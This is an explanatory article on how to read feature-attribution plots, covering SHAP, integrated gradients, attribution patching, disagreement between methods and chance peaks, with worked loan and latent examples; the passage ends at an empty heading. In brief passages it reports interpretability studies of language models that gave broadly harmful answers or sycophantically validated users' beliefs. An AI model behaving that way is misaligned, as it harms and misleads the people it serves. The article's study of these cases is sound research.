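# Reading attribution plots: why a peak does not show that a feature drives a model's decision

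## What an attribution plot shows and what people infer from it

An attribution plot shows how an attribution method divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the model's features. A feature can be anything that gets its own number, such as a field in a loan application, a word, or a unit inside a neural network. That number is the feature's attribution score, and a taller bar stands for a larger contribution.

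Researchers at banks and AI laboratories both work with attribution scores. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must give the applicant its "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. It computes a contribution for each factor in the application and selects the factors with the largest contributions for the letter to the applicant. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution scores to search inside a language model for the source of its harmful answers. In both settings, people infer from the tallest bars why the model behaved as it did. They mean quite different things by "why", and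 the plot is much better evidence for some of these than for others.

### From score to decision

A model that chooses between answers first computes a number for each answer, called its logit. A logit can be any positive or negative number, and a higher logit means more support for that answer. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities. A yes-or-no question needs only one number, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. The log-odds is zero when yes and no are equally likely.

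The useful quantity is often the margin between two answers, which is the logit of one minus the logit of the other. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, fed film reviews to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and took the logit for "wonderful" as the next word minus the logit for "awful". A positive margin means that the model gives "wonderful" a higher probability than "awful". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally trust margins more than probabilities. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out of a margin. Probabilities also distort the size of effects, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

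A model's decision depends on which side of a cutoff its score falls. When there are two possible answers, the model chooses the one with the higher logit, so the decision flips when the margin between them crosses zero. Lenders set their own cutoffs. For example, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a credit model that declines an application when the estimated log-odds of default exceed a cutoff. A feature can therefore shift the score a long way without changing the decision, and a small shift can change the decision for an applicant close to the cutoff. Attribution methods normally divide up the score without taking the cutoff into account.

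### What sits on the horizontal axis

The simplest kind of feature is an input variable, such as an applicant's income or one word of a review. Another kind is a neuron, a unit inside a neural network that produces a number, called its activation, for each input.

The third kind is a latent, which is one of the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at any one time. Researchers use latents because they are often easier to interpret than neurons, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes. Xie and Al-Moubayed worked with 32,768 latents at one layer of GPT-2 Small, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use about 2 million.

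Whoever builds a dataset names its input variables, but a neuron or latent has only an index, such as 14,203, until somebody labels it. To label a latent, people usually collect the texts on which it is most active and describe, by hand or with another language model, what those texts have in common.

### Reading the bars

A typical plot has the feature index on the horizontal axis and the attribution score on the vertical axis, with a horizontal line at zero. A positive bar means the method attributes an increase in the output to that feature, compared with a baseline, which is the reference value that represents the feature being absent. A negative bar means it attributes a decrease. A bar near zero means the method attributes little change in this output to the feature in either direction, though the same feature may have a tall bar on another input. A peak is a feature index whose score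 is well above the rest.

Whether a positive contribution is favourable depends on which output the plot explains. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data-protection law, contains two plots of the same rejected credit application, both made with SHAP, a popular attribution method. The plot for "good credit" starts at the average score of 0.7, and the features' contributions bring it down to 0.32. The plot for "bad credit" starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.68. Since 0.68 is larger than 0.32, the system classes the applicant as a bad risk. A variable that pushes towards rejection has a blue, negative bar in the first plot and a red, positive bar in the second.

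Sometimes the sign is missing because the person who made the plot took absolute values or rescaled the scores before drawing them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, ask researchers to report any such step, along with the exact output that the scores explain. Naming the output matters in a case like Xie and Al-Moubayed's. They computed attribution scores for a small classifier that they had trained on GPT-2's latents, then measured how changing those latents affected GPT-2's own choice of words. A peak in those scores describes the classifier and may not hold for GPT-2.

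### Changing a feature and rerunning the model

You can test directly whether a feature matters to a model's decision by intervening on it: set the feature to a chosen value, run the model again and compare the outputs.

**Ablation** removes a feature by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If setting one feature to zero lowers the "wonderful" minus "awful" margin, that feature was raising the margin.

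**Steering** adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, to see what effect strengthening the feature has. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered a well-behaved model with one latent at a time and had another model grade the answers for signs of misbehaviour.

**Activation patching** copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. A researcher saves the activations from the Louvre run, inserts one into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test isolates that information, whereas ablation would also remove anything else the activation carried, such as the fact that the text is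 in English.

Intervening on internal features requires a separate run of the model for each one. With 2 million latents this takes too much compute, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution, which estimates the effect of removing each latent without removing any of them. Other attribution methods do rerun the model on altered inputs, but they average over many alterations, so the height of a bar may not match the effect of any single change.

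### Five claims a peak might suggest

Somebody who sees a peak at feature 14,203 could come away with any of the following beliefs.

1. This method gave this feature a large score.
2. Changing the feature would change the output.
3. Without the feature, the decision would have been different.
4. The feature alone would have produced the decision.
5. The concept in the feature's label is the model's reason for the decision.

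The plot establishes only claim 1. The claims are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a feature can satisfy either claim 3 or claim 4 without satisfying the other.

People infer more from attribution plots than the plots show. Sarpong and Commey list statements from published applied papers, including that a feature "caused" a prediction and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. No standard attribution method supports either statement without strong extra assumptions. In *EUCA* (2021), a user study of explanation formats, some lay participants assumed that the bars in feature importance charts were causal. One of them, thinking about how to improve her health, took the chart as a guide to which factors to "target".

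The wording around a plot can encourage this. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a template for having a language model turn SHAP scores into prose for the person affected. The template defines a SHAP value as how much a feature "influenced the prediction", so a reader of the resulting prose would find it hard not to believe claim 2.

There is some evidence that showing scores can make decisions worse. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model's predictions of long-term unemployment. One group also saw SHAP explanations. The counsellors' decisions were worse when the explanation displayed a feature about which they already held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues think the display drew attention to that feature and away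 from other relevant ones, so the counsellors gave it too much causal weight. This evidence bears on the five claims only indirectly, because the counsellors' mistake is at least as much about unemployment as about the model.

In general, claim 1 is not guaranteed to be evidence for claim 2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a broad family of methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for classes of model that neural networks easily fall into. The theorem does not establish that this happens in a typical case. Scores helped a little in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision rules over ten named fields, then had an AI agent predict each model's decisions from ten examples. When the models gave no explanation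 of themselves or a misleading one, adding gradient-based attribution scores raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The scores therefore carried some information about which fields mattered, but a gain that small does not justify certainty about any single bar.

### One loan application

Shanklin and colleagues give a small invented example that shows how the claims differ. A model estimates the log-odds that an applicant will default. Missed payments add 3 to the log-odds, and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) add 4, but only when they occur together. The attribution method in the Wells Fargo procedure splits the 4 evenly, giving each of those two features a score of 2.

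Suppose the baseline applicant, who was approved, has log-odds of −6, and the lender declines anyone above 0. An applicant with all four problems then has log-odds of 3.5, so the lender declines them.

| Factor | Attribution score | Log-odds after correcting this factor alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 0.5 | declined |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 1 | declined |
| Short credit history | 2 | −0.5 | approved |
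| High utilisation | 2 | −0.5 | approved |

The peak is at missed payments, so claim 1 holds, but only for this method and this baseline. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, a past delinquency contributed most to one applicant's poor score when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When they kept the model and the applicant's record the same but compared the applicant with narrow passers whose payment histories were more similar, revolving credit contributed most.

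Claim 2 also holds, since clearing the missed payments lowers the log-odds by 3, but this depends on how this model works. Suppose instead that the lender's data recorded missed payments in two fields, and that the model added 6 if either field was set. The same method would give each field a score of 3, the same height as before, but clearing just one would not change the log-odds.

Claim 3 is false for the peak, because without the missed payments the applicant is still at 0.5 and still declined. It is true for the two shortest bars in the plot, because correcting either one removes the whole joint effect of 4. A letter with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, and as Shanklin and colleagues point out, an applicant whose utilisation figure was an error would have no prompt to check it.

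Claim 4 is false of all four factors. Missed payments alone would put an otherwise ideal applicant at −3, which is well within the range for approval. A short credit history alone would add nothing, even though the decision in this case depended on it.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes attribution methods as diagnostic, meaning that they explain why an applicant was classed as high risk but not which changes would be enough to reverse that classification. The arithmetic above suggests that even the first part of this description is too strong. If "why" means what the decision hinged on, the tallest bar in this plot does not identify it.

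Claim 5 is about the label. For an input variable, the gap between the label and what the model uses the variable for can look small. A field called "missed payments" presumably records missed payments, although the model may be using it as a stand-in for something that tends to accompany them. For a latent the gap is wide. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that one latent had the top attribution score in two separate studies, one of a model with broadly harmful behaviour and one of a model that validated users' beliefs when it should not have. Steering confirmed that the latent had a strong effect on both behaviours, which supported something like claim 2. But GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the latent as long-form political argumentation, and described what the model wrote under steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary language. They chose the label "provocative".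 Someone who had looked only at the activating texts might well have called the latent "politics" and taken the same peak as evidence that the model misbehaved because of politics.

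## How the scores are computed

Several formulas are commonly used to compute the height of a bar, and they can put the peak at different features even when the model is so simple that how it works is obvious.

### One model, three plots

For example, a model might compute f = 3a + 0.1b − 2c. When a = 1, b = 50 and c = 1, its output is 3 + 5 − 2 = 6.

The simplest score is the gradient, written ∂f/∂xᵢ for feature i, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly and everything else stays the same. In a linear model the gradients are the coefficients, so the scores are (3, 0.1, −2) and the peak is at a.

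Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's current value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The scores become (3, 5, −2), the three terms that add up to 6, and the peak is at b.

The score can also measure each feature from a baseline x′ instead of from zero, which gives (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. With a baseline of (0, 48, 1), the scores are (3, 0.2, 0). The peak is back at a, and c has no bar because its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

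| Feature | Input | Baseline | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient × (input − baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | **3** | 3 | **3** |
| b | 50 | 48 | 0.1 | **5** | 0.2 |
| c | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All of these columns are correct. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature at this input. The other two columns measure how much of the output the method attributes to the feature, compared with zero or with the baseline.

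In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference between sensitivity and credit with two investments. Over ten years, one grows by a factor of 1.05 and the other by a factor of 10. Somebody deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the gradient, which is much larger for the second investment. But if they started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first gets more credit despite its smaller gradient, because it accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000.

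The same thing happens with latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a gradient picks out latents that could push the model most strongly towards an answer, including some that were barely active when the model gave it. They recommend gradients for finding a good direction to steer with, and attribution for estimating what produced an answer the model gave.

### Completeness

An attribution method is complete if its scores always add up to the output minus the baseline output:

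φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i. In the table, the baseline output is 2.8, and the scores in the last column add up to 3.2, which is 6 − 2.8. With zero as the baseline, the gradient times input scores in this example also add up to the difference in outputs, but this is guaranteed only for linear models. The gradients alone add up to 1.1, which is not the difference between any two outputs of interest.

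Completeness is useful when the output is a quantity people care about, such as an insurance premium or a log-odds of default, because every unit of it then appears somewhere in the plot. However, it constrains only the total, so scores of (0, 3.2, 0) would also satisfy it, even though they would describe the model very badly. Ancona and colleagues considered a much stronger requirement, that the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output from removing that group. They proved that the gradient-based methods they studied, and occlusion, meet it only when the model is linear or behaves as if it were, because one number per feature is too little to record how features interact.

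### Flat regions and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in the current input, so it can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and computes f(x) = min(1, x), so the output rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 3 × 0 = 0. The plot would show no contribution from x, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

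In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used this function, written in a different form, to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement: if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature should have a nonzero score. Flat regions are common. For example, the formula that turns log-odds into a probability is nearly flat when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

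Their solution, integrated gradients, takes the slope at every point on a straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). For min(1, x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

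Integrated gradients is complete because its scores split the total change in output among the features. During a very small step along the line, each feature contributes its slope times the change in that feature, and the output changes by the sum of these contributions. Adding up one feature's contributions over all the steps gives its score, so the scores sum to the total change in output. Sarpong and Commey note that this argument works for any smooth path between the two points. The total depends only on where the path starts and ends, but the individual scores also depend on the route. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line partly because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

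A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With 10 points between 0 and 3, the example above gives 0.9, and with 100 points it gives 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the sum of the scores against the difference in outputs and adding points if the two do not match. This check detects numerical error, but it provides no evidence that the credit has gone to the right features.

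### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on them. The features are the players and the output is the payoff. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes as each one joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In symbols:

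φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The size of the group is s, the total number of features is n, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the loan application from the previous section, this calculation gives short credit history and high utilisation a score of 2 each. It assigns their whole joint effect of 4 to whichever feature it adds later, and it adds each one later in half of the orders.

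Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores are complete, a feature that is already absent scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that raises or preserves its contribution to every group. Their result does not determine v. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose a value or distribution to replace it, and that choice can move the peak.

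The main drawback is the amount of computation. Seven features have 128 possible groups and 20 have more than a million, which is about where Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation. Kernel SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, runs the model on only a sample of groups and estimates all the scores at once with a weighted regression. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly. For a linear model with independent features, each score is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If the averages in the first example were (0, 48, 1), the SHAP scores would be (3, 0.2, 0), the same as the last column of the table.

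Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are complete and use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller value, so the slope for x₂ is zero and integrated gradients gives scores of (1, 0), which plot as a single peak. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives scores of (½, ½), which plot as two equal bars. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

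### Attribution patching with a mean baseline

Attribution patching applies the same ideas to features inside a model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a version that estimates how mean ablation, which sets a latent to its average, would change the model's loss on a particular answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer.

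They run the model once on the prompt and the answer, and save the activations a at a middle layer. A backward pass then computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. For a latent whose direction is d, the score at one token (a word or piece of a word) is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where ā is the average activation over many prompts and the dot means projection onto the direction. The second factor is how far the activation is above its average in the latent's direction, and the first is the slope of the loss in that direction. There is a minus sign because ablation would move the activation from its current value back to the average.

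Suppose the slope is −0.2 and the activation is 3 above its average. The score is then 0.6, so the method predicts that ablating the latent would raise the loss by 0.6, making the answer about 45% less likely. A tall positive bar shows a large predicted increase in loss from an ablation that nobody has run yet.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these scores over the tokens of the prompt. They then subtract the scores for a second answer to the same prompt, one without the behaviour they are studying, and average the differences over many prompts. The subtraction should remove much of the credit for things the two answers share.

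One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every latent for one answer. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes an earlier version that takes its baseline from a second prompt instead of an average. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components a researcher tests. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than real activation patching for one fairly detailed analysis of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model. He also called the technique "useful but flawed" and proposed using it to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests.

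The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the current activation and the average, as it would in a linear model. Where this assumption fails, integrated gradients is one possible remedy. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it to score how strongly latents in one layer affect latents in a later one. Attribution patching scores are not complete in general, partly because of curvature and partly because the directions of different latents overlap, so several latents can receive credit for the same part of an activation.

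### Occlusion, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how much the output falls. This measures each feature's effect directly, but the model has to be run again for each one. For the loan application, occlusion gives 3 for missed payments, 2.5 for recent inquiries, and 4 each for short credit history and high utilisation. The last two, which had the shortest bars in the Shapley plot, now have the tallest. The scores add up to 13.5, but the applicant's log-odds are only 9.5 above the baseline. The total is too high because occlusion counts the joint effect of short credit history and high utilisation twice.

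LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of this method gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero.

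| Method | Score for a feature | Cost of one plot | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at the input | one forward and one backward pass | no |
| Gradient times input | slope × value | one forward and one backward pass | guaranteed only for linear models |
| Integrated gradients | average slope along a line × distance from baseline | usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | yes |
| Shapley values | average change when the feature joins | doubles with each extra feature if exact | yes |
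| Attribution patching, mean baseline | estimated effect of mean ablation | one forward and one backward pass per answer | not in general |
| Occlusion | drop in output when the feature goes to baseline | one run per feature, plus one | guaranteed only without interactions |
| LIME | coefficient in a local linear fit | often hundreds or thousands of runs | not guaranteed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | share of the output passed back | one forward and one backward pass | under some conditions |

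### The disagreement problem

How much the choice of formula matters depends on the model. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) studied methods that are complete, give zero to features the model never uses, and score a sum of two models by adding the scores for each. They proved that, for smooth models, any such method gives the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model, and under a further continuity condition their bound on it grows with the model's curvature. Methods that meet all these conditions and share a baseline therefore give similar scores for a nearly linear model. Similarly, Ancona and colleagues found that the credit-assigning methods they tested were equivalent on a very shallow network that classified film reviews.

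The disagreements are large for more realistic models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The comparison used eight models and four datasets of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. The measures of agreement included the fraction of top features that two methods share, the fraction that also have the same rank, and the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

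One of the models was a neural network that predicted risk scores for defendants from seven features. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for more than one defendant, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite order than the same order. Across the defendant and loan applicant models that have gradients, gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly, as you would expect if the first measures sensitivity and the second measures credit.

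For the news articles, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words from each method. In most comparisons, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. The overlap was much higher when they ignored rank. For example, gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. For images, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels, so their orderings were essentially unrelated. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large patches of the image instead of pixels, had a correlation of 0.90.

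Sampling noise probably explains little of this. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing significantly or used many more samples than earlier work recommended.

In interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods. In a separate study, 14 participants said they had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to choose between methods, and five described no way of choosing. When participants saw conflicting plots and explained which one they would rely on, about a third of the explanations were that it matched their intuition better. This seems like a bad way to choose, since a plot that can only confirm what someone already believes about a model doesn't help much in finding out how it works.

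Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting plots is correct, because the methods calculate different quantities. This is clearly right for gradients and integrated gradients, and the linear example shows why. But it is little help to someone reading a chart labelled "feature importance" who does not know which quantity it shows. Agreement between methods can also mislead. Gradient times input and integrated gradients have very similar formulas, so two matching plots from them are not much stronger evidence than one.

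*GRANITE* (2026) tries to separate the causes of disagreement between methods, tracing it to how a method fills in absent features and how it credits interactions. In one example, a feature enters the model only through a linear term, yet two ways of filling in absent features give it different scores because the feature is correlated with another.

Replacing the model can also change the scores, even if the predictions stay the same. In a study of 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found that the features scored as important were very similar across models of the same type, but much less similar between types, such as decision trees and linear models. A lender that replaced its credit model with an equally accurate one of another type could give applicants different reasons for the same decisions.

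## Peaks that come from scaling, averaging and chance

Two people who use the same model, formula and baseline can still get different peaks, because the peak also depends on how they plot the scores, how they average them over inputs, and how many features they search.

### Drawing the same scores differently

Suppose three features have scores of 2, −3 and 1. The first has the highest bar on a signed plot, but the second has the highest bar on a plot of absolute values, which doesn't show that this feature pushed the output down. SHAP's bar plot shows signed values for a single input but mean absolute values for a whole dataset, according to its documentation.

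How researchers handle negative attribution scores can decide a result. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used attribution scores from four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to predict which objects people look at. It found a consistent effect in all four models when negative scores were discarded, but not with the raw scores. Taking absolute values also changed some of the best-known randomisation results, from 2018.

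Many plots divide every score by the largest one. Scores of (0.02, 0.01) and (2, 1) then both become (1, 0.5), so the plot for an output that barely responds to any feature has as tall a peak as the plot for one that responds strongly. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends a shared scale for all the plots in a set. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and rescales every heat map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing methods. This is reasonable for comparing where each method's scores are high, but it discards their sign and size.

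Clipping has the opposite effect. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) draws each heat map with and without signs, which seems like good practice. It caps the colours at the 99.5th percentile so that isolated spikes do not make everything else hard to see. On a bar plot of 32,768 latents, the same cap would give the top 164 bars the same height.

A plot that shows only the top features can hide most of the total attribution. SHAP draws ten bars by default. If ten latents score 1 each and the other 32,758 score 0.01 each, a top-ten plot shows a total of 10 and leaves out about 328. An extra bar for the sum of the rest would show the omitted amount.

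Sorting by score always produces a slope down from a peak, even when the scores are noise. Sorting by index avoids this, but it can make neighbouring bars look related. In a plot of words they often are, but the index of a latent is arbitrary. If somebody swapped latents 7 and 14,203 along with their directions, the autoencoder would work exactly as before. In a plot of latents, three tall bars in a row are therefore no more evidence of a shared concept than three far apart.

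### One concept, several latents

A bar also shrinks when several latents share a concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. A simple classifier for words beginning with L improved sharply when it could use two latents instead of one, but a second latent helped little for words beginning with N.

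If one concept contributes 6 through a single latent and another contributes 3, the first has the taller bar. If the first concept is instead split across three latents that contribute 2 each, the second concept has the tallest bar. Adding up the scores of related latents would restore the first concept's peak, but someone first has to decide which latents are related.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes autoencoders that split a single two-valued attribute into ten or more latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of examples. Such a latent can have a full-height bar on one input but a bar only about a tenth as high in an average over all inputs. In a related problem called absorption, a general latent is inactive on some inputs that contain its concept because a more specific latent is active instead.

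It is unclear whether split latents should count as one feature or several. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study establishing that the split latents reported in GPT-2 Small have distinct causal roles.

### Averaging over inputs

A feature that scores +3 on one input and −3 on another has a mean of zero, although it matters on both. An average can also turn one extreme input into a peak. Here are three invented features, each scored on 100 inputs, with the peak for each kind of summary in bold:

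| Feature | Scores | Mean | Median | Mean absolute value | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on every input | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | +3 on 50, −3 on 50 | 0 | 0 | **3** | 3 |
| C | 80 on one, 0 on the rest | **0.8** | 0 | 0.8 | **80** |

C has the highest mean, although it contributes nothing on 99 of the 100 inputs. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* orders features by mean absolute value by default. According to its documentation, this favours features with a broad average impact over those with rare but large impacts, and users can order by the largest absolute value instead. The plot also shows a dot for every input, so a reader would see B's two groups and C's outlier.

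*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the choice of average made a large difference. It used a version of attribution patching to select the most important connections between the components of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, when the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. With averages as replacement activations and scores combined by sum, the method selected 28 connections. With replacement activations from another prompt, it selected 16, and the reported overlap implies that all of them were among the 28. With scores also combined by median, it selected 10, of which only 3 were among the 28. Yet the sets of 28 and 10 reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of inputs.

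### The tallest of 32,768 bars

An autoencoder has so many latents that some will get large scores by chance. Suppose no latent has any real effect, and each score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of n scores will be close to the value that a single score exceeds with probability 1/n, and on average slightly above it.

| Features searched | Average height of the tallest bar | Expected number of bars above 3 |
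|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 32,768 | 4.1 | 44 |
| 2 million | 5.0 | 2,700 |

A score of 4 would be remarkable for a latent named in advance, but it is ordinary for the tallest of 32,768. The ten tallest bars would typically run from about 4.1 down to 3.4 and could easily be mistaken for ten important latents. Taking absolute values first raises the average height of the tallest bar to about 4.3, because large negative scores then count too. People do search on this scale. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* searched 2 million latents for those whose activations fell most after fine-tuning, then tested whether they affected the model's behaviour.

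These heights can't be used as cutoffs, because real scores are rarely normal or independent. If the noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal one, the tallest of 32,768 bars would average 7.3 standard deviations. Correlations between latents usually lower the maximum. A tall bar therefore has to be compared with its own null distribution, the range of heights the tallest bar would reach if there were nothing to find.

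For example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the difference in scores between two answers to the same prompt. To build a null distribution for a plot like this, a researcher could flip a coin for each prompt to decide which answer to subtract from which, recompute every average and record the tallest bar. If K out of B such runs produce a bar at least as tall as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + K) / (B + 1)

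This formula is from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Twenty runs are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Recording the tallest bar from each run, whichever latent it belongs to, accounts for the search over all the latents.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to emotion, but it had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model. With all of BERT's weights randomised, some of its internal activity still correlates with whether a film review is positive, at p < 0.05.

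Correcting for the number of tests removes that result, but it does not help if the null hypothesis is too easy to reject. In another experiment, simple classifiers predicted sentiment from the trained BERT's activations much better than chance, but not significantly better than classifiers that used randomly initialised copies of BERT. The same problem could arise with attribution scores, though this experiment did not use them.

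The neuroscientists' figure also caused confusion. It showed only the locations that passed the threshold before any correction, and many readers misunderstood the study's message, according to *Go Figure* (2025). *Go Figure* recommends fading weaker results instead of hiding them, and using colour to show the size of each effect. An attribution plot could similarly show the other latents in grey behind the top ten.

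Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of the selected latents that are there by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that keep their correlations but carry no extra information about the answer. A latent is selected only if it scores clearly higher than its copy.

The tallest bar also tends to overstate its latent's real score. Suppose real scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 1, and measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 32,768 measured scores would average about 5.8, but half of that would be noise, so the same latent would average about 2.9 on fresh data. Researchers should therefore choose a feature on one set of inputs and test it on another.

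*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) follows this procedure, but selects latents by how strongly their activity is associated with a particular next word, not by attribution. It uses 60% of the data to train autoencoders, 20% to select latents and 20% to test them by ablation. Ablation specifically harmed prediction of the associated word for 45% of the selected latents, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The selection clearly found real effects, but more than half of the selected latents failed the test, perhaps in some cases because it was not sensitive enough.

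### How much scores vary

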